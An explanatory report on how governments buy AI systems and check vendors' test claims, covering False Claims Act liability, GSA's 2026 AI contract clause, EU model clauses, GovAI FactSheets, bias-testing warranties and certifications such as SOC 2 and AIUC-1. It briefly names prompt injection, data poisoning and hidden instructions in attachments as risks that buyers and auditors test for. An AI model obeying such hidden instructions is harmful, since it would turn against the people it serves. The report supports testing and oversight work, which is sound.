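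If the department finds out, it can send a written notice of non-compliance. The vendor must then submit and carry out a corrective plan within a set period, which might include running the missing tests at its own expense. If the vendor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment on the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history and terminate the contract. Under M-26-04, the materiality label is meant to support termination for default where a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Termination for default is much worse for a vendor than an ordinary cancellation, because the government can generally charge it the extra cost of buying a replacement, and future customers will see the record.

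The False Claims Act can add liability beyond the contract's own remedies. The Act applies to federal contracts generally, although M-26-04 does not mention it. The government must prove that the vendor knowingly made or caused a false claim for payment and that the falsehood was material. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so avoiding the test logs would not protect a manager.

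A vendor that loses pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim of about $14,000 to $29,000 (in 2025). On a $2 million contract with 24 monthly invoices, the penalties alone could total about $340,000 to $690,000. If a court found the system worthless to the government, the tripled damages would add $6 million, although that figure would normally be lower if the software did some useful work. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds, so the tester who ran 50 pairs and later read "500" in the report would have a strong financial reason to come forward.

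In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government does not make a requirement material just by calling it a condition of payment. Courts look at whether the falsehood could have affected the decision to pay. If officials knew about a violation and kept paying in full, that is strong evidence that it did not matter to them. An agency that collects system cards and never reads them therefore weakens any later case. It can reduce that risk by recording who reviewed each document and how the document affected the award.

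Liability also depends on the kind of statement. "We tested 500 pairs" is a checkable fact, so a vendor that knows it is false faces serious legal risk. A court would struggle to call "This model is ideologically neutral" false without an agreed test, because the claim is closer to an opinion. An honestly reported test result does not become a false statement if it fails to predict the model's later behaviour. A reseller that passes on a developer's card in good faith would probably lack the knowledge required for liability, but the developer could be liable if its false record caused the reseller to submit false claims.

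In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses while falsely representing that the software met cybersecurity standards. The government alleged that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. The settlement included no finding of liability, so it did not test how a court would apply *Escobar* to a vendor's technical documents.

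### GSA's clause from March to October 2026

GSA tried to write standard terms for AI that other agencies could use. Its first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March as clause 552.239-7001 and covered any contract for AI capabilities. On request, a contractor would have had to provide existing commercial documentation "sufficient to demonstrate compliance". The list included:

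- system cards or equivalent documents;
- the system's decision-making processes, logic and operating parameters;
- the methods used to test for violations of the two principles;
- known biases, limitations and performance metrics;
- evidence that privacy controls worked;
- anything else the government needed to evaluate the system's risks or complete an impact assessment.

The last item could have covered almost any safety test the contractor already held. Because of the word "existing", the government could ask to see a red-team report the contractor already had, but this paragraph gave it no power to order a new one. Under the draft, confidential documents would also stay secret unless the law required disclosure, but the draft made no exception for trade secrets.

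Under one provision of the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the contractor's or its supplier's own discretionary policies. If a chatbot refused 288 of 300 prohibited requests in a safety test, the result would normally count in the vendor's favor. Under this provision, an agency could have treated some of those refusals as breaches if the vendor's policy prohibited the requests but the law did not.

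The draft also gave the government the right to run automated tests on the deployed system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. The contractor had to provide the interfaces for these tests and make reasonable efforts to give agencies at least 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. An agency could have used that time to rerun its tests and compare the two versions.

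After strong criticism from industry, GSA extended the comment period and postponed the clause. On 17 June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presented a revised draft and opened a second round of comments. Law firms compared the two versions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) highlights a new sentence saying that contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that GSA had dropped the ban on refusals but tightened the duty to comply with the two principles. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to ensure it.

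The trade-secret exception is reasonable for source code and weights, which few purchasing officials could use anyway, but it causes more difficulty for test records. A developer could argue that its test prompts, scoring method or system prompt are trade secrets, and hand over a percentage score without the material needed to check it. Agencies could instead read sensitive records on the vendor's premises or have an independent tester read them under a confidentiality agreement.

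The June draft also let a contractor show due diligence without seeing any test records. The contractor could pass the clause's requirements on to the developer and other suppliers by contract, or obtain an attestation from someone with authority at each supplier "that requirements have been implemented". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither option was practical, because the big developers do not accept such terms or sign individual attestations for each customer. PSC, an association of government contractors, called the duty to pass terms on to developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC 2026). Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a federal contractor is using it.

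Vendors also objected to the two principles. The coalition argued that no current language model can guarantee truthful answers, so the word "must" made contractors liable for a known limitation of the technology. It also called "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and asked for testable criteria, which is a fair criticism because the draft gave no pass criterion for neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

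ACT (2026), a trade association, argued that the government could end contracts arbitrarily because it did not have to reveal how it tested for bias. Some secrecy makes sense because it stops vendors from training to the test, but vendors also can't fix faults they aren't shown. The June draft offered a sensible compromise by letting the government keep its benchmarks private during testing but requiring it to disclose, under confidentiality protections, the basis for any action it took against a contractor for bias.

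GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies without formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it earlier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe the changes.

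| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those where the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature, and the model handles government data |
| Duty on truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | "Ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" |
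| Ideological neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Required, without that example | Mostly removed |
| Government's own tests | At any time | At any time | Right kept, including tests for safety |
| Cap on the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | None | A percentage chosen by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |
| Supplier compliance | Contractor responsible for every AI service provider | Passed-on terms or attestations | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors; passed-on terms, attestations and records of those efforts |

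The industry got most of what it wanted on effort and money. On a $400,000 order, the vendor's liability for removing the system can't exceed $100,000. The vendor must report material violations within 72 hours, whereas the June draft required it to report any known departure from the clause. It must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. Because "material" is open to dispute, an agency would be wise to agree on a numerical threshold, such as a five-point drop in refusals of prohibited requests.

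The government's right to test the deployed system is the most valuable part of the clause for safety. It reduces the reseller problem, because an agency can query the product without first getting the developer's records. The test covers the whole system, including the integrator's prompts and filters. But the right covers only automated tests, and an agency needs people who can design them and interpret the results. The agency can also suspend the system at any time, so it can respond quickly if a test goes badly.

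Vendors that counted on the June draft's trade-secret exception should check the exact wording of the final clause, since GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. M-26-04 still requires contract terms on both principles, so an agency ordering through GSA will probably need to add its own wording on neutrality. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found relief among people who had commented on the earlier drafts, along with worries about how the clause would work in practice. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts in an update scheduled for 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

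### The attestation form for secure software

The government was reducing paperwork for ordinary software while expanding it for AI. M-22-18, an OMB memo of September 2022, required agencies to obtain a signed self-attestation from the producers of software they used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the common form in March 2024. A company's chief executive or an authorised representative declared on it that the company followed listed practices, such as protecting the systems it used to build software, tracking where components came from and checking for vulnerabilities with automated tools.

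The form was a first-party attestation and required no test records. An executive declared that the company checked for vulnerabilities, but the agency didn't learn how many the company had found or whether it had fixed them. A company that couldn't attest to every practice could submit a plan for closing the gaps, and one with an assessment from an approved outside assessor could submit that in place of its own attestation.

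OMB's memo M-26-05 dropped the general requirement in January 2026, about six weeks after OMB told agencies to request model cards. OMB called the earlier policy unproven and burdensome, and argued that the policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own risks, and may still use the form or ask a vendor for a list of its software's components.

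The criticism is partly justified, because every producer signed the same sentences and the form did little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Its main value was legal. It gave the government a specific statement by a named person, who could be prosecuted if they knew it was false. Making the form optional removes much of the paperwork, but it will also leave many agencies without such a statement to rely on when a product turns out to be insecure.

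GSA's clause accepts subcontractors' attestations as one way to demonstrate compliance, which brings back a similar instrument for language models. These attestations will have the same weakness if suppliers sign a standard sentence. A contracting officer can make them more useful by requiring each one to name the model version, list the tests and their dates, and commit the supplier to keeping the records for the life of the contract.

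## Model contract clauses and vendor fact sheets

Public buyers outside the US federal government can use published contract terms instead of drafting their own. A European city might attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its purchase contract. An American city might use the fact sheet and vendor agreement of the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José started in 2023. The European clauses entitle the buyer to much more test evidence, but the fact sheet is far easier for a vendor to complete.

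### The European clauses

The European model clauses build on standard clauses that the City of Amsterdam developed in 2018, according to the think tank ITIF's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024). Their use is voluntary, and the Commission calls the text a working document. A light version covers systems that are not high-risk. Once a buyer and a supplier attach the clauses to their contract, the clauses bind the supplier. A buyer can therefore obtain a technical file by contract before December 2027, when the AI Act begins to require one for most high-risk systems.

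The supplier must test the system before delivery, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test it in the buyer's environment. By delivery, the supplier must hand over a record of the risks it identified, the measures it took and the tests it performed. It must also hand over a technical file that closely follows Annex IV of the Act, including test logs and signed, dated test reports. Under the Act alone, those logs would stay with the provider. Unless the parties exclude it in an annex, the buyer can also request the test data, which an auditor could use to rerun the supplier's tests.

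The supplier must keep the risk and test records current throughout the contract and send each new version without delay. After a substantial modification, it must update the technical file and repeat the conformity assessment. As under the Act, changes planned in advance do not count as substantial, so a buyer should read the list of these changes before signing.

If records are missing or wrong, the buyer can demand all the information needed to show compliance. It can also audit the supplier once a calendar year or for any substantial modification, interview its staff and visit its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and compensates the supplier for its costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The audit report sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

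The clauses leave important gaps for the buyer to fill. They contain no right to terminate, so the consequences of a default depend on the main contract and national law. Delivery occurs when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions, so a buyer who wants to run an acceptance test first has to add that requirement. The annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy," and a buyer who doesn't fill it in has only the supplier's promise of an "appropriate" level.

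In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update really minor and finds that the accompanying commentary gives little help in applying the clauses. The blank accuracy page supports this criticism, because a small municipality that needs model clauses probably has no one who can choose a metric and a threshold.

### The GovAI FactSheet and vendor agreement

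San José started the GovAI Coalition after vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other agencies had the same difficulty. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition published its first templates the following March. Kim and Kesari (2026) report in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that by June 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies, and San José's council had approved making it an independent nonprofit.

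The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form with open text boxes where the vendor describes the test data and test conditions, the performance metrics and current scores, known biases, and the conditions under which the system performs poorly. The vendor also states whether it or an independent party has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read the study. The form has no box for the version tested, the test date or the sample size, so a vendor could answer every question and still not provide a usable test record.

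The vendor agreement makes the FactSheet part of the contract. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* contains a contract addendum with the same main headings as the coalition's agreement. The contractor attests that its FactSheet accurately represents the system, and promises to update it every year and within 30 days of any substantive change. Failure to comply with the addendum is a material breach. The District may also terminate the contract if an honest update shows that the system no longer meets its needs.

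A 30-day limit for reporting changes is too long for a buyer who wants to retest, because the District could use an altered system for a month before learning of the change. The addendum does require the contractor to give the District a way to monitor accuracy, for example through false positive and false negative rates. The District can also order the contractor to stop using a system immediately, and can give it ten days' notice to resolve a problem.

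The handbook's sample FactSheet, for a fictional company's sound classifier, shows the limits of attesting to a document. Most of the training clips contain voices or music, and according to the form, nobody has evaluated the bias this might cause. A contractor could truthfully attest to that form, and the District would have an accurate document but no test of the risk.

### From "tested for bias" to an enforceable clause

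A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the buyer normally has a claim without proving that the vendor lied or was careless. The warranty's value depends on what it states.

Suppose a city is buying software that flags housing benefit claims for a fraud check, and the vendor offers the sentence "Vendor has tested for bias". That sentence would be true if the vendor had once tested an old version on 50 claims and found that it wrongly flagged women twice as often as men. The city's lawyer might propose this instead:

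> Supplier warrants that it tested version 4.1, as configured for the City, on 2,000 honest claims by women and 2,000 by men, which the City drew at random from its settled 2025 cases. Supplier also warrants that the share of claims wrongly flagged differed by no more than 2 percentage points between the two groups. Supplier will keep the test logs for the life of the contract and let the City's auditor inspect them. Supplier will give 30 days' notice of any new version. The City will repeat the test on a fresh sample before it accepts version 4.1 or any later version. If a version fails, Supplier will correct it at its own expense within 30 days. If the corrected version fails, the City may terminate the contract and recover its fees.

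| | "Vendor has tested for bias" | The longer clause |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Any, even one no longer on sale | 4.1, and each later version before use |
| Metric | The vendor's choice | Share of honest claims wrongly flagged |
| Sample | Any size and origin | 2,000 claims per group from the city's own records |
| Result | Any, including a large gap | A gap of at most 2 points |
| Remedy | None stated | Correction, a retest, then termination and a refund |

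The sample size matters as much as the threshold. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims from both men and women, it will fail this test by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims from men and 8 percent from women, it will fail about nine times in ten. With only 200 claims per group, software with equal error rates would fail about 30 percent of the time, and the vendor would have good reason to refuse the clause.

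Software that wrongly flagged 40 percent of both groups would still meet the clause's requirements. The city also needs a threshold for the overall error rate and separate tests for any other groups it is concerned about.

Vendors can reasonably ask for time to fix a failure, and ACT asked GSA for a defined cure period before any termination under the federal clause. Thirty days is a workable compromise, since the District's ten days might be enough to change a setting but not to retrain a model.

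### What a buyer can test for itself

A buyer with access to the working system can check much of a vendor's record directly. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a testing framework for the UK public sector, written with testers from several departments. The framework is optional and covers systems that departments buy as well as those they build. It divides testing into nine modules, applied here to the benefit software.

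| Module | A test the city could run | Help needed from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data and inputs | Enter claims with missing or impossible values | To examine the training data |
| Functionality | Run settled cases, including incomes exactly on the eligibility limit | None |
| Bias and fairness | Compare wrongly flagged claims by group | None, if the city holds the outcomes |
| Explainability | Ask caseworkers whether the stated reasons make sense | To trace how the model reached a score |
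| Robustness and attacks | Reword a claim slightly; hide an instruction in an attachment | Permission for security tests |
| Speed and capacity | Submit a month's claims in one day | Agreement on the load |
| Integration | Follow a claim from the web form to the decision letter | Technical support |
| User acceptance and ethical review | Have caseworkers try it on realistic cases | Training |
| Monitoring | Rerun the tests after each update | Notice of updates |

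Boban also recommends an operational acceptance test before launch, to check whether staff can override the software, reverse its decisions and shut it down quickly. After launch, the override rate (the share of the software's decisions that staff change) can reveal poor performance or a lack of trust. A very low rate may only mean that staff have stopped checking the decisions.

The results go into a report that recommends proceeding, proceeding with conditions, or sending the system back for more work. A contract can tie payment to that recommendation, which gives the vendor a much stronger reason to fix faults than a complaint after payment would. The framework sets no general pass marks, so the parties should agree on their own before anyone sees the results.

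Boban advises retesting whenever a model changes, whether through new data, a new release or an altered pipeline. This is more demanding than the European clauses, which require a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If a developer updates a language model every few weeks, a buyer could automate a short set of tests for each release and run the full set only after large changes.

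### What buyers ask for in practice

Published European records contain little sign that buyers ask for such tests. In May 2026, a search of 750 notices from Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's tender journal, found only two AI purchases after conservative filtering, and neither notice referred to the AI Act. Two notices are far too few for a general conclusion, since zero out of two is compatible with as many as 78 percent of such tenders mentioning the Act.

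The same research scored 96 records in Estonia's public register of government AI from 0 to 4 on data governance, logging, transparency and human oversight. The mean was 0.84, even though Estonia is an unusually favourable case because it keeps such a register. However, the scores cover only public information, and a ministry may have full test logs in its files. They also leave out accuracy and robustness, so even a perfect score would not mean that a test record was public.

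Many buyers may not notice that they are buying AI. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) gives purchasing staff a checklist for spotting it. One item is whether the company's marketing uses words such as "personalized", "tailored" and "adaptive".

American contracts give firmer evidence. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard boilerplate made up 77 percent of the provisions and transparency 5.3 percent. Fairness and accountability, which includes bias testing, made up only 2.4 percent, or about 90 provisions, fewer than one for every two contracts. A separate set of more than 600 state contracts had an average length of seven years, so an agency that signs without a test clause can go without one for a long time. More than four in five of those contracts came through one cooperative purchasing platform, where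 other states can adopt terms that a lead state has negotiated. A good test clause in one of those master contracts would reach many more agencies than a good template on a website.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without such a clause. From 2013 to 2015 its software wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93 percent. They found no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent performance audits in the contracts for the software or its replacement. If 93 of every 100 accusations were wrong, a simple acceptance test in which a caseworker checked 50 of them by hand would have found about 46 errors.

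Vendors do not always supply the test information that buyers request. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and found that 21 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a metric but gave no number. Other vendors reported scores such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test data. None used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same questions. Some answered the performance question by citing savings in staff time.

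Vendors were much better at describing what their products were for. Kuehnert and colleagues attribute this partly to agencies wanting evidence for a decision while many vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete, so a vague answer could get through. The researchers advise buyers to treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to combine it with pilots, system tests or independent audits. That is sensible advice, but a buyer who wants to rely on the answers later should also put them in the contract.

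### Vendors' objections and buyers' replies

Confidentiality is the strongest objection. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed vendors who feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a warning that the coalition might publish vendors' answers. An optional European clause goes further by letting the buyer disclose the contents of the technical file, including the test logs.

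Buyers can reply that scores, sample sizes and test dates reveal little about how a product works. They can publish those and keep prompts, logs and configuration in a confidential annex, as far as public records law allows. But secrecy can keep the public from checking government decisions. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because the vendor called it a trade secret.

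The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), the contractors' association that commented on GSA's clause, warned that overly broad terms could discourage contractors from using AI at all. Suppliers have some reason to worry about the European clauses, under which they receive no extra fee for the extra work unless the contract provides for one. Kim and Kesari argue that standard wording shortens negotiations and that buyers can reserve full review for risky systems. In San José, the privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly and requires an impact assessment and a FactSheet only for high-risk ones.

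Some demands would be impossible to meet. ITIF objected in 2024 that error-free or complete data is often neither feasible nor necessary. The European clauses largely avoid this problem by requiring data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy and transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

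As in federal purchasing, some vendors cannot get the model developer's test records. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that smaller contractors in particular may not know as much about their supply chain as such clauses require. Kim and Kesari reply that clear standard terms help small companies, which have no government affairs team to work out what an agency wants.

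That reply is convincing for paperwork but less so for testing, because a test on 4,000 claims costs about as much for a company with ten employees as for one with 10,000. The city can lower that cost by preparing the sample and running the test itself, and then the small company also doesn't need to obtain the developer's records.

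## Certificates and auditors' reports that vendors show to buyers

A vendor that has no test records, or won't share them, may offer a certificate or an auditor's report instead. Buyers of AI products see three in particular. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures the company uses to keep its commitments. An AIUC-1 certificate covers an AI agent and requires technical tests of it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for AI agents, runs the AIUC-1 scheme.

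| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's management of AI | Controls over a service | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who checks | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC's testers and a separate auditor |
| Who oversees the checker | Usually a national accreditation body | The accounting profession and state licensing boards | AIUC |
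| Outside tests of the AI's behaviour | Not required | Not required | Required |

Some vendors hold all three, including Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms. None of the three replaces the European conformity assessment for a high-risk system.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for certifiers

To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex to the standard lists controls, one of which is to define and document how the company verifies and validates its systems. The company decides which controls it needs and justifies its choices in a "statement of applicability".

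The certifier therefore checks whether the company has a testing procedure and follows it. As with EN 18286, the European quality management standard, a company could meet every requirement and still sell a biased product. A good auditor might challenge a lax pass mark when reviewing the company's risk assessment, but the standard sets no figure to use instead.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds rules specific to AI. The audit team needs competence in AI as well as in auditing, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. Under the general standard, a certifier may not consult on a management system it certifies, and it must do regular follow-up audits during the certificate's three-year life.

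These rules make a certificate more trustworthy but don't change what it covers. An auditor who understands machine learning is more likely to notice that a company tests only in English, but still doesn't have to try any prompts on the product. Certifiers were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers the newer standard.

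The buyer should also read the certificate's scope line, because a certificate for "development of customer-service chatbots" at one office provides no assurance about the same company's hiring tool.

### SOC 2 and its levels of assurance

Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports as examinations by certified public accountants (CPAs) of the controls over customer data at companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's main US body, writes the standards for them. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that a type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. A type 1 report applies to a single date, and a type 2 report applies to a period, often three to twelve months.

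A chatbot company might have a control that requires its security team to test every model update for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) before release. For a type 1 report, the auditor would consider whether the design of this control was adequate on 1 March. For a type 2 report covering the following year, the auditor might select 20 of that year's 40 updates and look for each one's test record.

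If two of the 20 records were missing, the auditor would list them as exceptions, which are cases where the control did not work as described. Because the 20 were chosen at random from 40, the total number missing could plausibly be between two and ten. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the lapse, so a buyer who reads only the opinion page may not learn that the company released some updates without a recorded test. The exceptions and management's replies to them are among the most useful parts of the report.

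A SOC 2 examination gives *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion directly, for example that the controls operated effectively in all material respects. *Limited assurance* comes from a lighter engagement called a review, which relies largely on questions and analysis. The reviewer concludes only that nothing came to their attention that would require a material change to the company's statement. A "reviewed" safety claim is therefore weaker evidence for a buyer than an "examined" one. Both levels describe how sure the auditor is of a specific conclusion, so reasonable assurance that a company followed its testing procedure does not extend to whether the chatbot is safe.

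The AICPA's journal stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification (*The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*). The report is an opinion that covers only the controls in scope and the stated period, according to Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*, and does not guarantee that there are no security problems.

The company has considerable freedom over the scope of its SOC 2 report. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate, comes closest to the quality of an AI product's answers, so a buyer should check whether the report includes it. The company can also exclude its suppliers' controls, which is known as a carve-out. If the company builds on another developer's language model,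 the report may cover how the company manages that developer but not how the developer tested the model.

### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

At the end of 2026 no AI-specific SOC 2 criteria were in force, but the AICPA had published a draft revision in October. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the draft's new points of focus: AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The comment period runs until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. A company that waits until that date and chooses a twelve-month reporting period would give customers its first report under the new criteria around the beginning of 2029.

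Even then, a buyer could not assume that the auditor had examined every AI topic on the list. A point of focus is guidance on how to meet a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that, under the AICPA's existing guide, a company's controls need not address every point as long as they materially meet the criteria. A company with no control against data poisoning could still get a clean opinion if it and its auditor judged that it met the criterion in other ways.

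KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, lists model reliability, bias and explainability among the risks that may already be relevant to a SOC examination when a company uses AI to deliver its service. Whether they are relevant depends on the company's commitments to its customers. A buyer who wants an auditor's opinion on bias testing should therefore get the vendor to commit to it in the contract, and ask for the related controls to be included in the next report's scope.

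### AIUC-1's control on testing before deployment

Control C002 of the AIUC-1 standard requires internal testing before deployment when a change to the system needs formal review or approval. The control is mandatory for every type of agent and has a frequency of 12 months. These details come from myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, an unofficial copy that predates the standard's revision in the third quarter of 2026.

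| Evidence | Status | What the auditor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Test and approval records | Core | Results with the issues found and their severity; a risk assessment with decisions on fixes; sign-offs with reasons |
| Testing as part of software development | Supplemental | Settings that block a release until it passes the tests |
| Vulnerability scans | Supplemental | Scan results for the model files and the software libraries they depend on |

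The core evidence is better than what many buyers get now. A company whose agent schedules payments might have to show that it ran 400 adversarial prompts, found 12 problems, rated three severe and fixed two of those. It would also have to say which manager accepted the third severe problem and why. A buyer could then disagree with that decision, which a FactSheet without results doesn't allow.

But C002 gives the company a lot of discretion. It sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark, and it doesn't require the version number. The company also decides which changes need formal review. If it classed a new language model as routine maintenance, C002 would not require a new test before release.

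AIUC's own technical tests provide the outside check. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, AIUC first helps the company close gaps in its practices, policies and technology. AIUC then tests the agent in production for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. An auditor reviews the evidence last and decides whether the agent and the company conform to the standard. Testing in production is a strength because it covers the whole system.

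AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months, so a vendor that replaced its model the day after a test could serve customers an untested version for most of a quarter. The standard also changes each quarter. According to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, the second update of 2026 focused on agents' permissions, third-party risk and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. A buyer should ask when the vendor was last tested and which edition of the standard it met.

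The auditors are separate firms from AIUC. Schellman (2026) became the first in February, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of governance, policies and operational controls. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 normally answer to an accreditation body that did not write the standard. AIUC also helps clients prepare and runs the technical tests that precede the audit. A management-system certifier could not both help a client prepare and decide whether to certify it. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant, which protects the independence of the audit but not of the technical tests.

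AIUC's insurance business could make its certification more or less reliable. If AIUC pays when a certified agent causes damage, it has a strong reason to test the agent properly. That incentive is much weaker if other insurers bear the losses and AIUC earns mainly from certification, so a buyer could reasonably ask who pays the claims.

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The combination makes sense because a type 2 SOC 2 report can show whether a company followed its procedures for a year, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. It would work best if both parts covered the same product over the same period. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance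 Certification*, 2026), but a buyer in a specialised field such as medicine would still need tests on its own cases.

### What KPMG's 900 tests tell a buyer

In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, which KPMG calls an "agentic AI organizational intelligence platform". The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered invented facts, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection, among other things.

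A buyer can infer from the nine hundred tests that somebody made a serious effort, since a vendor would run far fewer for a sales demonstration. The four named categories are also relevant to a business agent. But KPMG gave no failure rate, severity ratings or breakdown by category, so the same statement would be true of very different products.

| Hypothetical result of 900 tests | Failure rate | What it would mean for a client |
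|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0% | Very good, if the tests were hard |
| 45 small errors, such as a wrong job title | 5% | Annoying but probably tolerable |
| 9 leaks of confidential documents | 1% | A reason not to buy |

The product with the 1 percent failure rate is the worst of these, so a failure rate without severity would still not be enough.

The breakdown also matters statistically. If the tests were spread evenly over 12 kinds of risk, only 75 would cover prompt injection, and no failures in 75 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and an attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of working at least once in 300 attempts.

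PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that the coding assistant Cursor went through thousands of technical evaluations across a dozen risk categories. Buyers can't tell from this larger total whether the tests were harder or easier than aIQ Capture's, or whether Cursor just had more rewordings of the same prompts.

PowerToFly also reports that certification produces a full audit report alongside the certificate and a badge for display. A client considering aIQ Capture should ask KPMG for that report and look for these details:

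- the version tested, the language model inside it, and the tools and data it could reach;
- the number of tests and failures for each risk, with severity ratings;
- the results before and after any fixes;
- the definition of a failure, and who or what marked the answers;
- the names of the testers and the auditor, and the dates of their work.

If the report does not list the failures, the client can ask for the test records. KPMG could withhold the exact attack prompts for security reasons and still disclose the number of failures.

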